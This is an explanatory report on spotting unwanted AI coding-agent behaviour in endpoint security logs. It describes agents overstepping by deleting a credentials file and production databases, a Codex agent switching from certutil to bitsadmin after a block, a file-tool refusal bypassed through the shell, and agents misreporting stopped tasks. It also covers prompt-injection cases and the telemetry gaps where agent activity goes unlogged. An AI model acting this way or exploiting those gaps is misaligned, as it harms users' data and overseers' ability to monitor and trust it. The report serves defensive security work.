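# Detecting unexpected behaviour by AI tools in endpoint security logs

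## How endpoint sensors work and how AI tools run code

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is security software that runs on the computers people work on, called endpoints, and records what programs do, including which other programs they start, which files they change and where they connect. Traditional antivirus software instead looks mainly for files with known malicious content. When recorded activity matches a rule written to catch attacks, EDR can warn a security analyst, stop the program or cut the computer off from the network.

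AI agents now produce a growing part of that behaviour. An agent is software in which a language model runs in a loop, choosing actions that tools carry out, usually with all the user's permissions. A coding agent may start hundreds of programs in an afternoon, most of which neither its developer nor its user chose in advance. Some of these actions will be unwanted. Finding them in EDR records is hard partly because "unexpected" can mean that an action resembles a known attack, departs from the usual pattern, exceeds what someone permitted, or is unrelated to the user's request.

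### Processes and events

Most of the record describes processes. A process is a running instance of a program, and nearly everything a computer does, from opening a file to making a network connection, happens inside one. According to Donohue's *Better know a data source*, an explainer from the security company Red Canary, about 97 percent of the company's Windows detection rules use process data.

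Every process has a parent, the process that started it. If a user opens a command prompt and types the name of a program, the command prompt is the parent and the program is the child. The chain of parents above a process is its ancestry, which analysts rely on heavily. For example, a command prompt that a user opened is ordinary, but one that a word processor started suggests a malicious document.

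The command line is the program name and arguments used to start the process. The arguments often matter more than the name. For example, Windows includes `certutil.exe`, a utility for managing certificates. It is harmless when it displays a certificate, but with the arguments `-urlcache -split -f` and a web address, it downloads a file. Attackers like to use it for downloads because it is already on the machine and Microsoft made it.

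### From the operating system to the analyst

Suppose a program starts `certutil.exe` with those download arguments. Windows creates the new process and its first thread (the sequence of instructions that the processor will run). Before the thread begins, Windows calls any driver that has registered for such notices. A driver is code that runs inside the operating system with more power than ordinary programs have. Windows passes the driver a structure that includes the command line and the identity of the parent process. Microsoft's *CreateProcessNotifyEx routine* explains that the driver can make the process creation fail by writing an error code into that structure. An EDR sensor with such a driver can therefore record a new process and also block it before the program executes any instructions.

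The sensor turns the notice into an event, a small structured record with a time, a program, a command line, a parent and a user. These events make up the telemetry. *Carbon Filter* (2024), a paper about alerts in the EDR product Carbon Black, describes what happens next. Sensors continuously send telemetry to a central service, which applies behavioural rules to it. The service then looks up the reputation of the processes involved, filters and groups the alerts, and stores them so that analysts can search them and the underlying telemetry. If the service identifies a known malicious process, it notifies the sensor, which terminates the process. This happens later than blocking the process at creation, so the process may already have done its work.

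A human analyst works through the queue of alerts. Microsoft says that its product Defender for Endpoint combines alerts that share a technique or an attacker into a single "incident", and keeps telemetry for six months so that an analyst can go back to the start of an intrusion. Microsoft also says that the product is not meant to log every operation on a machine and that the sensor deliberately throttles repeated identical events, so the absence of an event is weak evidence that nothing happened.

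A detection rule is a condition over events, and its author has to decide what happens when it matches. A blocking rule stops the action, so a mistake immediately disrupts someone's work. An alerting rule lets the action proceed and adds an item to the analyst's queue, so a mistake wastes the analyst's attention. A silent rule only marks the event, so that other rules or a later investigator can combine it with other marks. Silent rules suit behaviour that is mildly suspicious but too common to interrupt.

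How much AI agents show up in EDR data depends a good deal on which of these rules are counted. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examined a week of the security company's Windows telemetry from June 2026. The blocking rules that fired most often on activity downstream of agents were those for access to stored credentials. Among silent rules, the largest groups were for evading defences and communicating with outside servers, because agents routinely make network calls and start child processes with command lines similar to those attackers use.

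### The agent loop

The working definition of an agent in *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) fits the endpoint well. An agent connects to a language model, either over a network or on the same machine; runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions; and has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a command shell, the file system or a browser. Both a commercial coding assistant and a home-made script of a few dozen lines can meet this definition.

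The agent program starts the loop by assembling a text that contains the user's request (the prompt), standing instructions and a list of available tools, each with a description and a format for its arguments. It sends this text to the model, which outputs either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. For example, a tool call might request the tool `run_command` with the argument `npm test`. The agent program asks the user for approval if its settings require that, then executes the tool call. It appends the result, including any error message, to the text and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model outputs an answer with no tool call.

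The model only produces text. An ordinary program with ordinary rights runs the code, so the processes in the telemetry descend from that agent program just as they would from a terminal window. Some tools leave even fewer traces. Canale and Soulis point out that an agent starts no shell when it edits files or makes web requests from inside its own process.

Take a user who types "install the dependencies and run the tests" into a coding agent, in a folder that holds a JavaScript project. Dependencies are the outside software packages that the project needs, and `npm` is the usual program for installing them. A plausible run looks like this:

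| Tool call from the model | What starts on the computer |
|---|---|
| List the folder and read `package.json`, the project's description file | A shell and two small utilities, or nothing new if the agent reads files itself |
| `npm install` | A shell, then `npm`, which downloads packages; where its settings allow, `npm` also runs install scripts that came with the packages, and these can start further shells or a compiler |
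| `npm test` | A shell, the test program and several worker processes; one test fails because it needs a browser that is not installed |
| `npx playwright install chromium` | A shell and an installer, which downloads a browser and writes it to the user's profile |
| `npm test` again | The same processes as before, and now a browser without a window |

A one-sentence request has led to five tool calls and perhaps several dozen processes. The user typed none of the commands and didn't ask for a browser to be downloaded, though most developers would accept that as a necessary step. The install scripts are even further removed from the request, since strangers wrote them and their text may never have been in the model's context.

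The fourth row also shows why agents behave differently from older automation. A conventional script usually stops when it meets an error, but an agent returns the error to the model, which often tries another way to do the same thing. The agent loop handles a security block like any other error. Sophos recorded a case in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, tried to download a Python installer with `certutil.exe` and a rule blocked it. Over the next ten minutes the agent tried several variations of the command, which the rule also blocked. It then switched to `bitsadmin.exe`, another Windows utility that can fetch files, and a different rule blocked that. The address was the official Python site, so the purpose was almost certainly innocent.

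### The Model Context Protocol

An agent's developer can build tools into the agent, but users also want to connect it to their own databases, browsers and issue trackers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, is a common format for these connections. In MCP, the application that contains the agent is called the host, and a program that offers tools is called a server. The host creates a separate component, called a client, to maintain the connection to each server.

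The client requests a server's list of tools, and the host adds them to the list sent to the model. When the model outputs a call to one of them, the client forwards it to the server. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives an example in which the client sends the tool name `weather_current` with a location (San Francisco) and a unit system, and the server returns the temperature and wind in a line of text. A tool that deletes files or runs database commands uses the same types of messages.

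Despite its name, an MCP server often runs on the user's own laptop. The Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) gives the current rules for the local transport, in which the client launches the server as a child process. The two exchange messages, one per line, through the server's standard input and output streams. To shut the server down, the client closes the input stream, waits, and terminates the process by force if it does not exit. If the server crashes, the client should start it again, so new processes can appear without any user action.

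A configuration file specifies what the host launches. The Model Context Protocol project's guide to local servers gives an example for Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application: the command `npx`, the option `-y`, the name of a package that works with files, and two folders. `npx` fetches the package if necessary and runs it, and `-y` confirms the installation without asking the user. The two folders are supposed to limit what the server can access, but the server's own code enforces that limit. The server "runs with your user account permissions", according to the guide, so a faulty or malicious server could ignore the folder list.

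The launch command is itself a risk. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives an example of a launch command that runs a package and then sends the user's private SSH key, a credential for logging in to other machines, to an outside address. An application that offers one-click installation of local servers must therefore first show the user the exact command in full.

With the network transport, Streamable HTTP, the server usually runs on another machine and the client sends it web requests. For example, Sentry, a service that collects software errors, runs its MCP server on its own platform. The endpoint then has a connection from the host to Sentry but no child process, and the tool's actions happen on Sentry's machines. Since the July 2026 version of the protocol, which the maintainers announced on the Model Context Protocol blog, each request is self-contained and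 carries the tool's name in a header, so a company's network gateway can filter on that name without parsing the message.

The Model Context Protocol specification states that tools "represent arbitrary code execution and must be treated with appropriate caution". It requires hosts to obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce this. Users can also turn off the consent prompts. For example, Anthropic's Claude Code, one of the agents in the Sophos telemetry, was running with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option.

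### How common agents and MCP servers are

JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90 percent of professional developers used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68 percent used them daily, based on a worldwide survey of more than 15,000 developers between May and July 2026. JetBrains sells programming tools, including AI ones, but it weighted the sample by region, employment and familiarity with its own products. More importantly for this report, the figures include agents that run in the cloud, which leave no processes on a laptop. The share of developers with an agent on the endpoint must therefore be somewhat lower, but the survey does not give it.

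The best available figure for MCP use comes from a scan of nearly 10,000 developer environments by the security company Snyk, which found at least one MCP server in 50.8 percent of them (*What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk*, 2026). Snyk sells a product for securing such environments and drew part of its sample from that product's early adopters. They probably use more of these tools than most developers do, so this figure is better treated as a high estimate for developers in general.

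*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system at Uber that reads the local files of several coding agents. The system had reached more than 7,200 computers and was processing over 10,000 agent sessions a day. Techzine reports a claim by the EDR vendor CrowdStrike that its sensor detects more than 1,800 AI applications across nearly 160 million installations, but that total covers AI applications of every sort, not only agents.

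### Prompt injection

In this loop, tool results go back to the model as text in the same stream as the user's request, and the model cannot reliably tell information from instructions. Users cannot remove this weakness by being careful. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits it by placing text in data that an agent will read, and the agent follows that text as an instruction. Griggs's *The double-edged sword of MCP* calls the result "model hijacking" and describes the simplest version, in which an attacker leaves a manipulated prompt on a public page and waits for an agent to fetch it.

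Prompt injection can come from tool descriptions as well as web pages, because both are sent to the model. For this reason, implementers of the MCP specification should treat tool descriptions as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Snyk reports 392 confirmed prompt injection findings in tool descriptions across the environments it scanned, but the count does not show how many agents followed the injected instructions.

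Li and colleagues give an example of what obeying such instructions would look like. A user asks an agent to summarise a ticket in Jira, a tracker for work items, and the agent reads the user's SSH keys and makes a web request. The agent is the program the user installed, and it has permission to open those files because the user does.

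## What makes behaviour undefined or unexpected

An action is unexpected only relative to a standard. In Li and colleagues' example, an agent opens the user's SSH keys while summarising a ticket. This is unexpected given that the user asked for a summary, but it may be usual for that computer, since developers' tools routinely open SSH keys. Anyone who calls an action unexpected should therefore be able to name the standard it fails.

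An action is undefined when no standard covers whether it should occur. Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why a website deployment keeps failing. The agent runs the deployment script to see the error, but this time the script works and a half-finished version of the site goes live. The user neither asked for a deployment nor ruled one out, and the company has no policy about agents and deployments. The operating system let the script run, but only because nobody had thought about blocking it. A better detector would not help, because someone first has to decide whether agents may deploy the site in this situation.

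Gaps like this are probably normal in agent use. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that users cannot specify every permission in advance, because new sub-goals come up during the work. A request such as "fix this bug" leaves many edge cases open. Some depend on facts about the user's situation that are not in the prompt, so even a more capable model could not settle them.

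(Programmers also use "undefined behaviour" for code on which the definition of a programming language places no requirements, such as C code that reads past the end of an array. That is a different subject.)

### Four standards

Three of the standards are older than AI agents. *Specification-based Anomaly Detection* (Sekar, Gupta and colleagues, 2002) divides intrusion detection into three approaches. Misuse detection compares activity with signatures of known attacks, so it is accurate for those attacks but misses new ones. Anomaly detection learns a profile of normal behaviour and flags departures from it. It can catch new attacks, but it raises many false alarms because systems often do legitimate things they have never done before. In specification-based detection, people write down which behaviour is legitimate, whether or not anyone has observed it yet. The standards these approaches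 use are, respectively, known attacks, the usual pattern of the machine or program, and what someone permitted.

The user's request is a fourth standard, and it matters much more with agents. With a conventional program, the user's choice of program and menu item determines most of what will happen. An agent receives a request in a sentence and the model works out the steps, so it makes sense to check whether each step serves the request.

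"Permitted" can mean more than access rights. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) point out that an action can contain no attack pattern and stay within the agent's access rights, yet still be wrong for the job the agent was deployed to do. For example, a security agent may properly analyse text that contains a prompt injection, but a travel-planning agent should not follow that text. They propose writing a profile of each agent from the organisation's policies, the agent's role and the developer's configuration. If these conflict, the organisation's policies take precedence over the role, and the role over the configuration. They deliberately exclude the user's request as a source because users can be mistaken or malicious. The profile describes in detail what the agent is permitted to do, and an action can fall outside it even when it does exactly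 what the user asked.

The four standards can lead to different conclusions about the same behaviour, such as a script that reads a private SSH key and then connects to another computer. Attackers do this to steal keys, but developers also do it to deploy software. In this example, the only relevant attack rule matches connections to a list of tunnelling services. These services make a program on a private computer reachable from the internet, and attackers often use them.

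| What happened | Matches a known attack | Unusual for this machine | Not permitted | Not requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the user's request, the agent runs the weekly deployment, which the company routes through a listed tunnelling service | Yes | No | No | No |
| At the user's request, the agent deploys to a new company server for the first time | No | Yes | No | No |
| At the user's request, the agent runs the weekly deployment to a company server, as it always has, although company policy reserves deployments for people | No | No | Yes | No |
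| The user asks for a summary of a ticket, and the agent runs the weekly deployment, on the usual day and to the usual server; policy allows agents to deploy | No | No | No | Yes |

A product with only the attack rule would raise one alert here, on a deployment that everybody wanted. The deployment that broke company policy and the one that nobody requested could leave identical events, with the same script, key and server. An analyst would need the policy document and the sentence the user typed to tell them apart.

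Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, express the same idea formally. They treat security as a relation between an action and its context, and define the context at step *t* as

*C*<sub>t</sub> = (*p*, *Tr*<sub>t−1</sub>, *M*<sub>t</sub>, *E*<sub>t</sub>, *S*<sub>auth,t</sub>, *G*)

where *p* is the user's prompt, *Tr* the earlier actions and their results, *M* the agent's memory, *E* the state of the outside systems, *S*<sub>auth</sub> the sources with authority to give commands, and *G* a graph of who may access what. Two runs can contain the same action in different contexts, and the action may be a violation in only one of them. EDR telemetry covers part of *E* and some of the effects of *Tr*. The prompt and the memory are in the agent program.

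### Malicious, unauthorised and mistaken

Security writing often uses "unexpected" as a euphemism for "malicious", but the two words mean different things. Whether an action is malicious depends on whether the person behind it intends harm, not on how unusual it is. An employee who copies customer records every day and has started selling them is acting maliciously, even though the copying is routine. The first deployment to a new server is unusual but harmless.

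An action is unauthorised if nobody with the authority to allow it has allowed it. The deployment in the table that broke company policy is unauthorised, even though the user meant well and the deployment may have gone perfectly.

A mistaken action comes from an error about the world or about what a command will do. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports such an accident. A junction is a link that makes one folder appear inside another, so a program that follows a junction while deleting one folder can empty a second folder elsewhere on the disk. An agent can make this kind of mistake while doing exactly what the user asked, with full permission.

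An analyst cannot tell from the label "unexpected" how to respond to an alert, because the response depends on the kind of action. If the analyst confirms that the action was malicious, they will probably isolate the machine and replace its credentials. If it was a mistake, the urgent job is to restore the affected files. If it was unauthorised but well-meant, the response is mostly to change settings.

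### Three hard cases

Injected text can hijack an agent. *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint*, an article about Microsoft Defender, describes a coding assistant that reads a project's README file. The file contains a hidden instruction to read `.env`, where projects often keep passwords and access keys, and send its contents to a web address. If the agent complies, it may use PowerShell or the common download tool `curl`, both of which the company already allows. The action is malicious, but the intent is that of the person who wrote the instruction, and the user is the victim.

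Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, classify this as a "confused deputy" problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. They locate the fault in the source of the command. The user could properly have given the same instruction, so checking whether it sounds harmful cannot determine whether the program should follow it.

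An agent can overstep with no attacker involved. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) casually asked four coding agents to tidy up a folder with five files. Two were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and the fifth, `.env.old`, was the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted it. Similar deletions have happened outside the laboratory. In 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records, and in 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor erased a production database at PocketOS along with its backup. Wang and colleagues trace the Replit deletion to a configuration that gave the agent write access to production systems during a development task, so the deletion was within its access rights.

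Qu and colleagues call an action "overeager" if it lies outside *A*, the set of actions that the prompt authorises "explicitly or implicitly", and either changes something or reads from a sensitive place such as the SSH folder. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what a prompt authorises implicitly. The researchers decided what *A* contained for their test scenarios, but nobody does this for a real request on a real laptop. For example, it is unclear whether "tidy up" covers a file whose name ends in `.old`. A careful agent would ask before deleting it. If an agent deleted it without asking, many people who didn't know it was the only copy would call the deletion undefined rather than clearly wrong.

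In their position paper, Siu and colleagues also distinguish two ways an agent can overstep. An agent that deletes the production database while fixing a full disk still has the right objective, but that objective does not justify the deletion. An agent that starts changing password rules for the whole organisation while investigating one user's failed login has switched to a new objective. A monitor that checks only whether each action serves the agent's current objective would miss this switch, because the new password rules serve the new objective.

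An approved agent can do something harmful because its user requested it. For example, an employee who is about to leave might ask a company-approved agent to copy the customer database to a private account. Checking the source of the command would not expose the problem, because the employee is the legitimate user, and neither would checking the action against the request, because the agent did what it was asked. A detector could flag the copying only by comparing it with known attacks, the usual pattern of activity or a rule about customer data.

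A worse case is when the request comes from someone other than the user. *Commanding attention*, by Griggs, reproduces a prompt from the s1ngularity attack that told AI command-line tools to search a computer for cryptocurrency wallets and key files and list their locations in a text file. The attackers put their text where a user's prompt normally goes, so a monitor that compared the agent's actions with the prompt would have found no mismatch.

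### The argument that conventional EDR cannot flag this

Some vendors and researchers claim that conventional EDR cannot deal with cases like these. Alspach (2026), in *SentinelOne's Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is 'Flying Blind'*, quotes the product chief of the security vendor SentinelOne as saying that traditional EDR tools cannot see agents because agents sit inside their own platforms. The Uber paper by Li and colleagues makes a narrower claim: EDR sees a file write but not the prompt or reasoning that led to it, so it cannot distinguish an agent that is stealing credentials from one that is saving a configuration file. The narrower claim is more plausible, and in full the argument for it runs as follows:

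1. Endpoint sensors record effects, such as process starts, file writes and connections, and not reasons.
2. An agent's actions run under trusted programs with the user's own rights.
3. The same effects occur in ordinary work.
4. Agents have neither a specification nor a stable baseline.
5. So the logs alone cannot separate wanted from unwanted actions.

Endpoint sensors usually don't record the reason for an action, but a prompt passed to an AI agent on the command line would appear in the process event. Griggs notes that Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI store users' prompts in files on the same computer, and conventional EDR could in principle collect them. Whether the logs show the reason also depends on whether they include these files.

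The point about trusted programs and user rights depends partly on how the agent is set up. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends running coding agents under their own user account where possible, which would at least give their events a different user name. Even without a separate account, trust helps an agent escape notice only where detection relies on spotting a strange program or a breach of access rights. The rules that blocked Codex from using `certutil.exe`, for example, applied to a Microsoft program run by an approved agent.

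The argument's conclusion follows only if wanted and unwanted actions produce the same patterns of events about equally often. In Siu and colleagues' position paper, one author constructed a plausible legitimate scenario for each of the 45 injection tasks in two benchmarks, AgentDojo and WASP. Sending someone's passport and bank details to an outside address, for example, could be part of a visa application. These scenarios show that every one of the actions could be innocent, but not that innocent cases are common. Canale and Soulis make a related argument about programs that look exactly like agents.

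*SoK* (2025), a paper on trust and authorisation in agents, supports both the claim about specifications and the claim about baselines by noting that an agent executes a program that the model puts together at run time. It also equates predicting an agent's behaviour with the halting problem, the problem of telling whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no general procedure can solve. This argument seems too broad, because the halting problem applies to ordinary software as well, and a monitor only has to judge the actions that an agent takes, without predicting all of them. A specification also doesn't have to be complete to be useful. Wang and colleagues give the example of a rule that lets an agent read files only in one project folder, which a machine can check without knowing anything about the task. Similarly, a baseline could be stable at a coarse level if an agent kept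 varying its commands but never accessed the browser's saved passwords.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion has a strong and a weak reading. In the strong reading, the events carry no information about whether an action was wanted. Write *E* for a pattern of events, *U* for unwanted and *W* for wanted. By Bayes' rule,

odds of *U* given *E* = prior odds of *U* × P(*E* | *U*) / P(*E* | *W*)

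The strong reading requires the last ratio to be close to 1 for every pattern, which the premises don't imply. The weak reading, that the events carry some information but not enough to act on without other evidence, is much easier to believe. In a hypothetical case where 1 agent session in 10,000 is unwanted and a pattern is 500 times as common in unwanted sessions as in wanted ones, the pattern is an excellent clue, but only about 1 in 21 sessions that show it would be unwanted.

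The argument also treats missed harm and false alarms as the same problem. An injected instruction that leads to one file read and one web request may match no rule, so the harm goes unnoticed. In the Sophos telemetry, rules fired on agents that were almost certainly doing innocent work. This telemetry counts rules that fired, so it is evidence about false alarms but not about missed harm. Reducing false alarms can also increase missed harm, because a company that exempts its approved agents from a rule also exempts any that are hijacked. According to The Hacker News (2026), harmless agents, agents run by attackers and hijacked agents now all produce the same kinds of events, including access to browser credentials and writes to startup folders.

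### The case for existing methods

The opposing view starts from the fact that harm has to happen somewhere. To steal a key, an agent must open it and send it out, and to survive a restart, it must change something that runs at startup. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, call the operating system's kernel and the network stable boundaries that every agent interaction has to cross, however much the agent software changes. (They use this to argue for a monitor that also reads the agent's traffic with the model, so they don't think system events are sufficient.)

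Most of the premises were already true of human intruders. An attacker with a stolen password works through trusted programs, has the user's rights and leaves no record of intent in the telemetry. The Hacker News cites a CrowdStrike report in which 82 percent of detections in 2025 involved no malware. Security companies developed behavioural rules largely because of such intrusions. Nobody has a complete specification for a human user either. On this view, agents add volume and variety to a problem that EDR already handles tolerably well. Griggs says AI command-line tools are nothing special in telemetry, and that watching parent processes and sensitive files still works.

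A defender of existing methods can also accept that the events are ambiguous. Elastic, a security company, describes a Mac on which Claude Code started shells that logged in to an application through a free tunnelling service, published a local program to the internet and installed a startup item to keep it available. The telemetry fits both a user managing a private dashboard and something worse. Elastic advises keeping such alerts prominent even when the parent process is a trusted coding agent. An analyst can see that the machine is exposing a service to the internet, and will do so again after a restart, without knowing the purpose. Similarly, Sophos judged one agent's decryption of browser credentials almost certainly benign but still thought the rule was right to fire. Whether that alert counts as a false positive depends on whether the rule is meant to detect malice or risk.

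This reply is convincing for outcomes that are dangerous whoever causes them, and it covers the credential theft in the hijacking case fairly well. It is less useful when the harm happens on another company's server, where an agent can delete records through a remote MCP server and leave only a record of a network connection on the laptop. Griggs also concedes that agents are so unpredictable that different methods will be needed at some point, since the same prompt can lead to very different chains of processes on two computers with different MCP servers. The tidying request is harder still, because coding agents constantly delete old files from project folders and no sensible rule would alert on that. Deleting `.env.old` did damage because it held the only copy of the credentials, which a file-deletion event does not show.

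## What the logs record and omit when an agent acts

The argument that conventional EDR cannot flag an agent's unwanted actions rests on the premise that sensors record effects but not reasons. An experiment by Griggs from autumn 2025 lets us check this premise record by record. Griggs had Claude Code create a file in the user's home folder on Linux in three ways: with a built-in tool, through a local MCP server, and through a remote MCP server. The sensor was Red Canary's own, which collects events with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel (the core of the operating system).

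### One file, created three ways

The table gives the main fields of the published records, with long folder paths shortened. `node` runs JavaScript programs, and Claude Code was one at the time. `uv` installs and runs Python software, and FastMCP is a Python library for writing MCP servers.

| Test | Event | Process and command line | Parent | File or connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in tool | File creation | `node`: `node …/bin/claude --model claude-sonnet-4-20250514` | `env` | `demo-claude` |
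| Local MCP server | Process start | `uv`: `uv run --with fastmcp fastmcp run …/tools/server.py` | `node`, running `claude` | None |
| Local MCP server | File creation | `python3.13`: `…/python3 …/fastmcp run …/tools/server.py` | `uv` | `/home/ssm-user/Demo` |
| Remote MCP server, user's machine | Outbound connection | `node`: `node …/bin/claude --model claude-sonnet-4-20250514` | `env` | From port 49174 to port 8000 on the other machine |
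| Remote MCP server, server's machine | Inbound connection | `python3.13`: `python server_http.py` | `bash` | From port 49174 to port 8000 |
| Remote MCP server, server's machine | File creation | `python3.13`: `python server_http.py` | `bash` | `/home/ssm-user/demo_http` |

When Claude Code uses its built-in tool, the log contains one relevant event. The Claude Code process created the file about two and a half minutes after it started, without launching another process. An analyst can infer that Claude Code created a file called `demo-claude` at a certain time, but not what the user asked for or what the file contains. The event alone doesn't show whether the model chose to write the file, because Claude Code also writes files for its own housekeeping, including the history file that holds the user's prompts. Here the file name makes it clear that the model did, but a less obvious name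 might not.

The local MCP server leaves a longer process chain in the logs. Claude Code started `uv`, `uv` started Python, and Python created the file, so an analyst can trace the file back through the parent processes to Claude Code. The command line also includes the name of the server's script, which the analyst can read.

`uv` started about two seconds after Claude Code did, so the process start shows only that the user had configured this server. The model's later request to use the tool was sent to the server as a message on standard input and produced no event. In this test, the tool was a Python function that took a file name and wrote the file. A malicious server that wrote the same file without a request from the model would produce the same records.

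With the remote server, the user's machine logged an outbound connection from the Claude Code process but nothing about a file. The connection occurred 1.6 seconds after Claude Code started and about a minute before the file appeared on the other machine, so it was probably part of the client's first exchange with the server, not the tool call. If so, the user's machine would have logged the same connection even if the model had never used the tool.

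Griggs controlled both machines and could compare their logs. Port number 49174 appears in both connection records, which links them. Process ancestry doesn't link the server's activity to Claude Code, because the parent of the Python process is a shell from which someone started the server about six minutes before Claude Code ran. A company that uses another firm's MCP server doesn't get the log records of the file event or the inbound connection.

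An analyst can recover a little of this from configuration. Microsoft says Defender for Endpoint now discovers the local and remote MCP servers that supported agents on Windows are set up to use. An analyst might use that list to match an unexplained connection to a server, such as the one for the company's ticket tracker, and look up which tools that server offers. The list would not show which tools the agent called, or with what arguments.

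### A session as a series of system calls

In *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, Hernández and Lo Prete (2026) recorded the system calls made by Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI for the security company Sysdig. System calls are the requests programs make to the kernel to open a file, start a program or use the network. In one session, the agent ran its loop five times in ten seconds. The developer saw a single answer, while the sensor recorded 64 program starts, several outbound encrypted connections and a process tree several levels deep.

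In Linux terms, one turn of the loop looks roughly like this:

1. The agent reads the model's reply from a network connection that it keeps open.
2. It creates a child process with `clone` or `fork`, and the child calls `execve`, which replaces its program with the `bash` shell.
3. The shell starts the requested command in the same way, and the command may start further programs.
4. The command opens files or connections and sends its output back to the agent.
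5. The command and the shell exit, and the agent writes the output to the network connection for the model to read.

Then the next turn begins with a new shell. Each shell in the Sysdig session ran one command, yet there were almost 13 program starts per turn, presumably because the commands started other programs in turn. (A process can call `execve` more than once, so 64 program starts need not mean 64 processes.)

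Short-lived shells alternating with network traffic are a fairly good sign that an agent is running. The command lines are more useful to an analyst because they show what the agent ran. The user's request and the model's reasoning travel over an encrypted connection, so an ordinary sensor records that the agent communicated but not what it sent or received.

System events can also show that what an agent tells its user is wrong. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on the same three command-line agents in which the identifier of a background task referred to a wrapper around the process, not the process itself. An agent can therefore report that it has stopped a task while the process keeps running. An endpoint log that records process starts and exits would show a start but no exit for that process.

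Not every action goes through a shell. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) compares the source code of eleven agents. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has a shell as its only tool, so anything it does to the computer begins with a command. Claude Code has 43 tools, and Codex can express tool calls as code for V8, a JavaScript engine. An agent with many tools of its own has less need to start a shell, so it will tend to leave fewer command lines behind for the same work.

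What the log records also depends on the agent's settings. For the experiments in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), the researchers switched off Claude Code's built-in tools, made Codex's own shell read-only and gave both agents a single MCP tool that ran shell commands in a container. The agents therefore edited files with shell commands. Even with its usual tools, an agent may switch from its file tool to the shell partway through a job. Li, Huang and colleagues found that when an agent's file tool refuses to write to a file, the same write can succeed through the shell. The log would then show the shell changing the file, but not the file tool's earlier refusal.

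### What the sensors leave out

Coverage depends on the sensor and its settings. Sysmon, a Microsoft logging tool that is now part of Windows, records events but, according to Microsoft, does not analyse them. Defender for Endpoint is a full EDR product. The table compares how the two cover common agent actions.

| What the agent does | Sysmon | Defender for Endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Creates a file | Yes | Yes |
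| Reads an ordinary file | No event type | Only with an opt-in rule |
| Opens a network connection | Off by default | On by default |
| Sends code to an interpreter that is already running | No event type for the code | Opt-in rules for some script languages |
| Runs commands in Windows Subsystem for Linux 2 | Not from the Windows side | Needs a separate plug-in |
| Uses a tool on a remote MCP server | At most the connection | The connection, and perhaps the server's configuration |

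**Actions inside the agent's own process.** A sensor records a program's activity mainly when the program uses the operating system. If Claude Code compares two versions of a file that it has already loaded, or selects a tool, nothing changes outside the process, so the sensor records no event. Changes to the disk go through the operating system, so the built-in tool in Griggs's test still produced a file event.

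Logs can omit even some changes to the disk. Microsoft's *Understanding Sysmon events* lists events for creating, overwriting and deleting files, but none that covers adding a line to an existing file. An agent could add a command to a shell's startup file this way, and the command would run whenever the user opened a terminal. Defender's standard file table does cover modification, according to Microsoft's *DeviceFileEvents*.

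A company needs data from the agent program to see the tool calls themselves. Microsoft now offers runtime protection for Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI that uses the agents' hooks, points where an agent runs outside code before or after a step.

**Code sent through input streams.** Sensors record a process's command line when the process starts. An agent can start one shell, keep it open and send commands to its standard input, as in an example by Canale and Soulis. The process event then shows `bash` with no arguments. If the agent sends `npm test`, the shell starts `npm` and the sensor records that process. But shells run some commands, such as `echo`, without starting a process. Python can also read a whole program from its input. The log then shows that Python started, and perhaps some files and connections, but not the code responsible for them.

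Sysmon records when programs create or connect to named pipes, one of the channels Windows programs use to communicate, but it has no event for the text sent through them. Defender customers can collect script execution events for languages such as PowerShell and JavaScript, but a security team has to write a rule and choose the devices it applies to.

**File reads** are probably the most important omission for credential theft. Sysmon has no event for a program opening an ordinary file to read it. It does record raw disk reads, which bypass the normal file system, but a coding agent has no reason to perform them. If an agent reads the user's SSH key with a built-in tool, it starts no process and Sysmon logs no read. The key then goes to the model as part of the agent's normal loop, probably over a connection that is already open. Only a later step, such as a `curl` command that sends the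 key to another address, would leave evidence for the analyst to examine.

Defender can record more through opt-in rules, including one for file access, but Microsoft limits each rule to 75,000 events per device in 24 hours. Once a device reaches the limit, the rule stops collecting until the period resets. JavaScript projects can contain tens of thousands of files, so a rule covering a whole project folder might reach the limit after an agent runs a few searches. A rule for the SSH folder alone would be much more practical. These rules work only on Windows, so they would not have helped on Griggs's Linux machine.

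Defender's "SensitiveFileRead" event is a partial exception. According to *Detect sensitive and confidential files sent by Email*, a page on KQL Search, a site that collects Defender queries, Defender logs this event when a process opens a file that Microsoft's or the company's own data rules classify as sensitive. That might cover a spreadsheet of customer records, but a `.env` file full of passwords would need a rule that recognises it.

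Trend Micro, another security vendor, also doesn't record file reads by default. Its Linux sensor records opened files only after the customer turns on a "hypersensitive mode", and Trend Micro lists the same requirement for Windows. Sensors usually omit reads because of volume, since programs read files far more often than they create them. A sensor can still record a short list of important reads, and Sysdig's rules for coding agents include reads of sensitive files.

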